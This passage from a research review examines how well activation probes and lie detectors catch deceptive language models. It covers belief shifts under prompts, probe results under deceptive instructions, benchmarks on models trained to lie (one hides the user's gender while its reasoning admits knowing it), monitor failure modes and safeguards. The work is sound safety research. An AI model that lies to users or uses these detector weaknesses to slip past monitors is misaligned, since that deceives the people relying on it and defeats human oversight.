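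The labels for another group of examples assume that the success postulate holds, meaning that the model believes what the prompt tells it. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that these prompts give the model the relevant facts privately, so MASK asks no neutral questions about them. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) doubt that the model believes the prompt in one example, where it guards a secret facility and the President asks about a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply included stage directions such as "I snap to attention", which suggests that it was writing fiction.

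A prompt may change a belief that the model held in a neutral context. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, they found it very hard to get it to say otherwise. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect, so they doubt that obedience explains the result. By contrast, telling Gemini to stop role-playing after a MASK prompt almost always made it name its real identity. They infer that plausible prompts can change what a model believes about itself. If so, a monitor that relied only on the belief measured in a neutral context would raise a false alarm when Gemini said it was Qwen.

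### What a deceptive instruction changes

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, looked for the effect of pressure in models' activations. They asked models to label statements "True" or "False" under an honest, neutral or deceptive instruction, and recorded the residual stream just before the answer. They then fitted probes of the kind introduced in *Truth is Universal*.

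| Measurement | Honest instruction | Neutral instruction | Deceptive instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, correct answers on plain statements | 97.1% | 97.3% | 10.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, correct answers on plain statements | 97.9% | 98.1% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, probe accuracy at layer 16 | 82.6% | 85.6% | 79.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B, probe accuracy at layer 21 | 82.5% | 84.7% | 84.2% |

Under the deceptive instruction, the models' answers reversed, but the probes stayed about as accurate. Mistral-7B, however, mostly didn't follow the instruction and still labelled 92% of the plain statements correctly.

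The probe results are encouraging, though they don't show that a truth representation flipped. Long and colleagues fitted a separate probe for each instruction to predict the answer that instruction called for. Under the deceptive instruction, that answer is always the opposite of the truth, so the same probe with its direction reversed would have read the truth equally well. The truth was therefore still readable while the models gave false answers. Whether one frozen probe could have read it under all three instructions remains open.

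The evidence for a flip comes from sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In Llama, the average features under honest and deceptive instructions diverged sharply between layers 10 and 16, while those under honest and neutral instructions stayed close, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. But the features were averaged over whole datasets, and CommonClaim, one of the main ones, contains equal numbers of true and false statements. If the deceptive instruction had only swapped how the model represents true and false statements, the average would not have changed. The shift must include something else, perhaps a response to words such as "dishonest" in the prompt.

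Long and colleagues suggest that the models keep the factual signal and choose the opposite answer in later layers. They acknowledge that their probes can't prove this, and they did not intervene on the activations. A monitor's reliability depends on whether a probe fitted without such an instruction still gives the right score when one is present.

### How well lie detectors perform

Most published lie detectors try to recognise lying directly, without comparing a statement with a separate reading of the model's belief. Their results are indirect evidence about whether that comparison works, but they show how well activation readings carry over to new contexts.

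Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on activations from models under honest and dishonest instructions, and reported catching at least 96% of lies with a false alarm rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) replicated the work in *Did you lie?* and found a mistake in the released code, which set the alarm threshold using individual token scores pooled across responses instead of the average score of each response. After the correction, the detection rate on the role-playing dataset fell to 73.2%.

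Liars' Bench found that detectors performed near chance in many settings, including on models trained to lie. But some of those models may not have been lying. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of such models and found little evidence that most held the beliefs they were supposed to be concealing. A model trained to call the sky green might believe it, or might only have learned to produce the sentence.

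They therefore trained 13 new models, all based on Qwen 3.5 27B or Qwen 3.6 27B, whose written reasoning states the belief that their answers deny. One writes in its reasoning that it knows the user is female, then tells the user it has no information about their gender. To check whether the beliefs extended beyond the training data, they gave these models tasks such as translating a sentence into French, where verb endings reveal the speaker's gender. The Qwen 3.5 models trained on the user's gender acted on it in 60% of cases, and the Qwen 3.6 models did so in 78%.

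The table compares detectors on prompted and trained lies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe in the style of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
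| Probe on the model's reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier on replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

A language model that read the written reasoning was best at detecting the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. It had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had selected examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief. On prompted lies, tested across 31 models with up to a trillion parameters, all four detectors did better on more capable models.

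The first row is another case where a good ranking is not enough, because the probe's threshold was almost useless even though its AUROC on trained lies was still 0.75.

Nobody can label a statement a lie without first establishing what the model believes. The lies in every test set are therefore ones that some other method could already identify, and detectors may do worse on other lies.

Labels based on a change of answer can also be unreliable. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, recorded models' answers in a neutral context, then looked for contradictory answers under pressure. When GPT-5 reviewed the candidates with full information, about 25% of the labels changed. The researchers then trained Gemma 3 models to classify transcripts. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lies in the training data, but reached only 0.70 to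 0.75 on new kinds. One of their explanations is that some prompts changed the model's beliefs, so the detector learned to spot a change of context.

EleutherAI had similar trouble with probes in a July 2026 lie-detection contest. Each of the five linear probes it tested afterwards ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies on at least one new dataset. EleutherAI's best text-only entry had an average AUROC of 0.926, almost as high as the 0.945 of the entry that also used the models' internals.

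A detector can score well on text without measuring what the model believes. EleutherAI paired 120 trivia questions with the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." Gemma 3 27B could reliably answer half the questions and none of the others. Three judge models distinguished the two groups with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76, although the replies were identical. The judges apparently used their own knowledge to guess which questions Gemma could answer. Such a judge would mistake a model's sincere but unusual ignorance for a lie.

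Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, but might still be useful alongside other audits. Laboratories use them in roughly this way. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a tool that turns activations into text, and Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that such tools were forming the basis of monitors Anthropic runs in production. Anthropic's interpretability team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

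### Two criteria for a benign violation

No published experiment appears to have measured which violations of the postulates cause a monitor's mistakes, so the classification proposed here is argued from the evidence and is not an established result. Under this classification, a violation is benign if it meets either of two criteria.

1. A rational agent with the same evidence could commit it.
2. It leaves the comparison between statement and belief unchanged.

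The first criterion covers a model that does not accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The low score for that claim violates the success postulate, but it may correctly measure the model's belief. If the model then outputs that gravity follows an inverse square law, the monitor has the right belief to compare with that statement. This criterion shows only that a violation could be benign, so the tester still has to check that the other scores fit the rational explanation.

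The second criterion covers some changes that no rational agent would make. In the harbour example, the score for copper conducting electricity fell to 0.84, lower than Bayesian updating would allow. But if the model says that copper conducts electricity, a monitor with an alarm level of 0.1 correctly raises no alarm either before or after the premise.

| Violation | Provisional verdict | Likely error | Check that would reveal it |
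|---|---|---|---|
| The model refuses a premise | Benign if it has reason to doubt the source | False alarm, if the tester assumes that it accepted the premise | See whether the premise's consequences also keep their scores; vary the source's reliability |
| Scores follow a role | Misleading | Missed lie | Score the claim outside the role and after the role ends |
| Unrelated scores shift | Benign if they stay well away from the alarm level | False alarm on honest statements | Score unrelated true and false statements; replace the premise with random characters |
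| A belief falls just below the acceptance threshold | Benign | False alarm, if the alarm level is the same threshold | Compare the score with the Bayesian bound; move the threshold |
| Negation reverses or distorts the score | Misleading | Missed lie or false alarm | Score the statement and its negation separately |
| Scores depend on wording | Misleading if the verdict changes | Missed lie or false alarm | Score several equivalent wordings, including the model's own |
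| A retracted claim keeps its score | Misleading if the reading no longer matches the belief | Missed lie or false alarm | Score "The user said X" as well as X; compare with a context that never asserted X |

Negation failures can cause both missed lies and false alarms. The polarity-sensitive probes described earlier can score a true statement and its negation both high, and a false statement and its negation both low. A monitor using such a probe would miss the lie if a model said that Paris is not in France, and would raise a false alarm if the model truthfully said that Paris is not in Australia.

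Failed retractions are harder to classify because the score can stay high for different reasons. Suppose a user withdraws the claim that the bridge is closed, and the score for that claim stays high. If the model still believes the claim and says that the bridge is closed, the monitor correctly treats this as an error, not a lie. If the model has accepted the retraction and the probe is detecting a memory of the old text, the monitor would miss the lie when the model says that the bridge is closed. It would also mistake an honest "The bridge is open" for a lie.

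### The same violation in different uses

Scores that follow a role are harmless in a game where everyone knows the model is playing Darwin. Nobody relies on Darwin's claims about the aether, and the scores may help a designer check that the character is consistent. The same behaviour is serious when a model represents a company. Hopkins and colleagues' data include a media representative who blames a drug recall on packaging when the real concern is contamination. If the score follows the representative's story, the monitor does not flag the false safety information that a customer receives.

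The share of a monitor's alarms that are correct also depends on how common lies are. If a monitor catches 73.2% of lies and raises an alarm on 1% of honest statements, about 98.7% of its alarms are correct in an audit where half the statements are lies. When one statement in a thousand is a lie, only 6.8% are correct.

Suppose an irrelevant context shifts the scores enough to double the false alarm rate to 2%. In the audit, 97.3% of alarms would still be correct, so the shift hardly matters. When lies are rare, that share would fall to 3.5%, and reviewers would have almost twice as many statements to check. A tester can therefore call such a shift benign only for a stated use and alarm level.

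### Safeguards for the comparison

The most useful safeguard is to measure the model's belief both with and without the context that creates the pressure. When the model asserts X, each of the two belief scores for X can be high or low, which gives four cases.

| Score of X without the context | Score of X with the context | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | A lie |
| High | High | A sincere statement, whether or not it is true |
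| Low | High | A change of belief, or pressure that moved the reading |
| High | Low | Evidence against X, or a reading that reversed |

If the context contains both evidence and pressure, a third reading with the evidence alone can help with the two unclear cases. Suppose "The bridge is open" scores 0.05 with no context, 0.08 after an ambiguous notice, and 0.60 after the same notice with a promised reward. The notice alone raises the score by only 0.03, so the monitor should not treat the 0.60 as a new belief. If the notice alone had raised the score to 0.60, a change of belief would be the better explanation.

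Control statements show whether the context affects readings in general. Cooney and colleagues ask a model that conceals the user's gender similar questions about the user's age and hair colour, which it is not concealing. A monitor needs such controls in the context where it will operate. If the monitor also flags answers about hair colour, it has probably learned to recognise the setting or the type of question. The controls should also include anchor statements like those described earlier.

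The third safeguard is to fit the probe on mixed contexts, but variety alone isn't enough. When Hopkins and colleagues combined several kinds of lies in the training data, their detectors did no better on new kinds. When Cooney and colleagues gave a probe more varied training data, its median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Mixed fitting helped in Jayabahu's game because the added cases separated the truth from the prescribed answer. The mixture should therefore contain true and false statements under each kind of pressure, including cases where the context calls for the truth and cases where it calls for a falsehood.

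Testers should keep at least one kind of pressure out of the probe's training data. For example, they could train the probe on direct instructions, rewards and role-play, freeze it, and then test it on conversations where users insist on a wrong answer. They should report missed lies and false alarms separately at the alarm threshold the monitor will use, because AUROC can be high even when that threshold no longer works.
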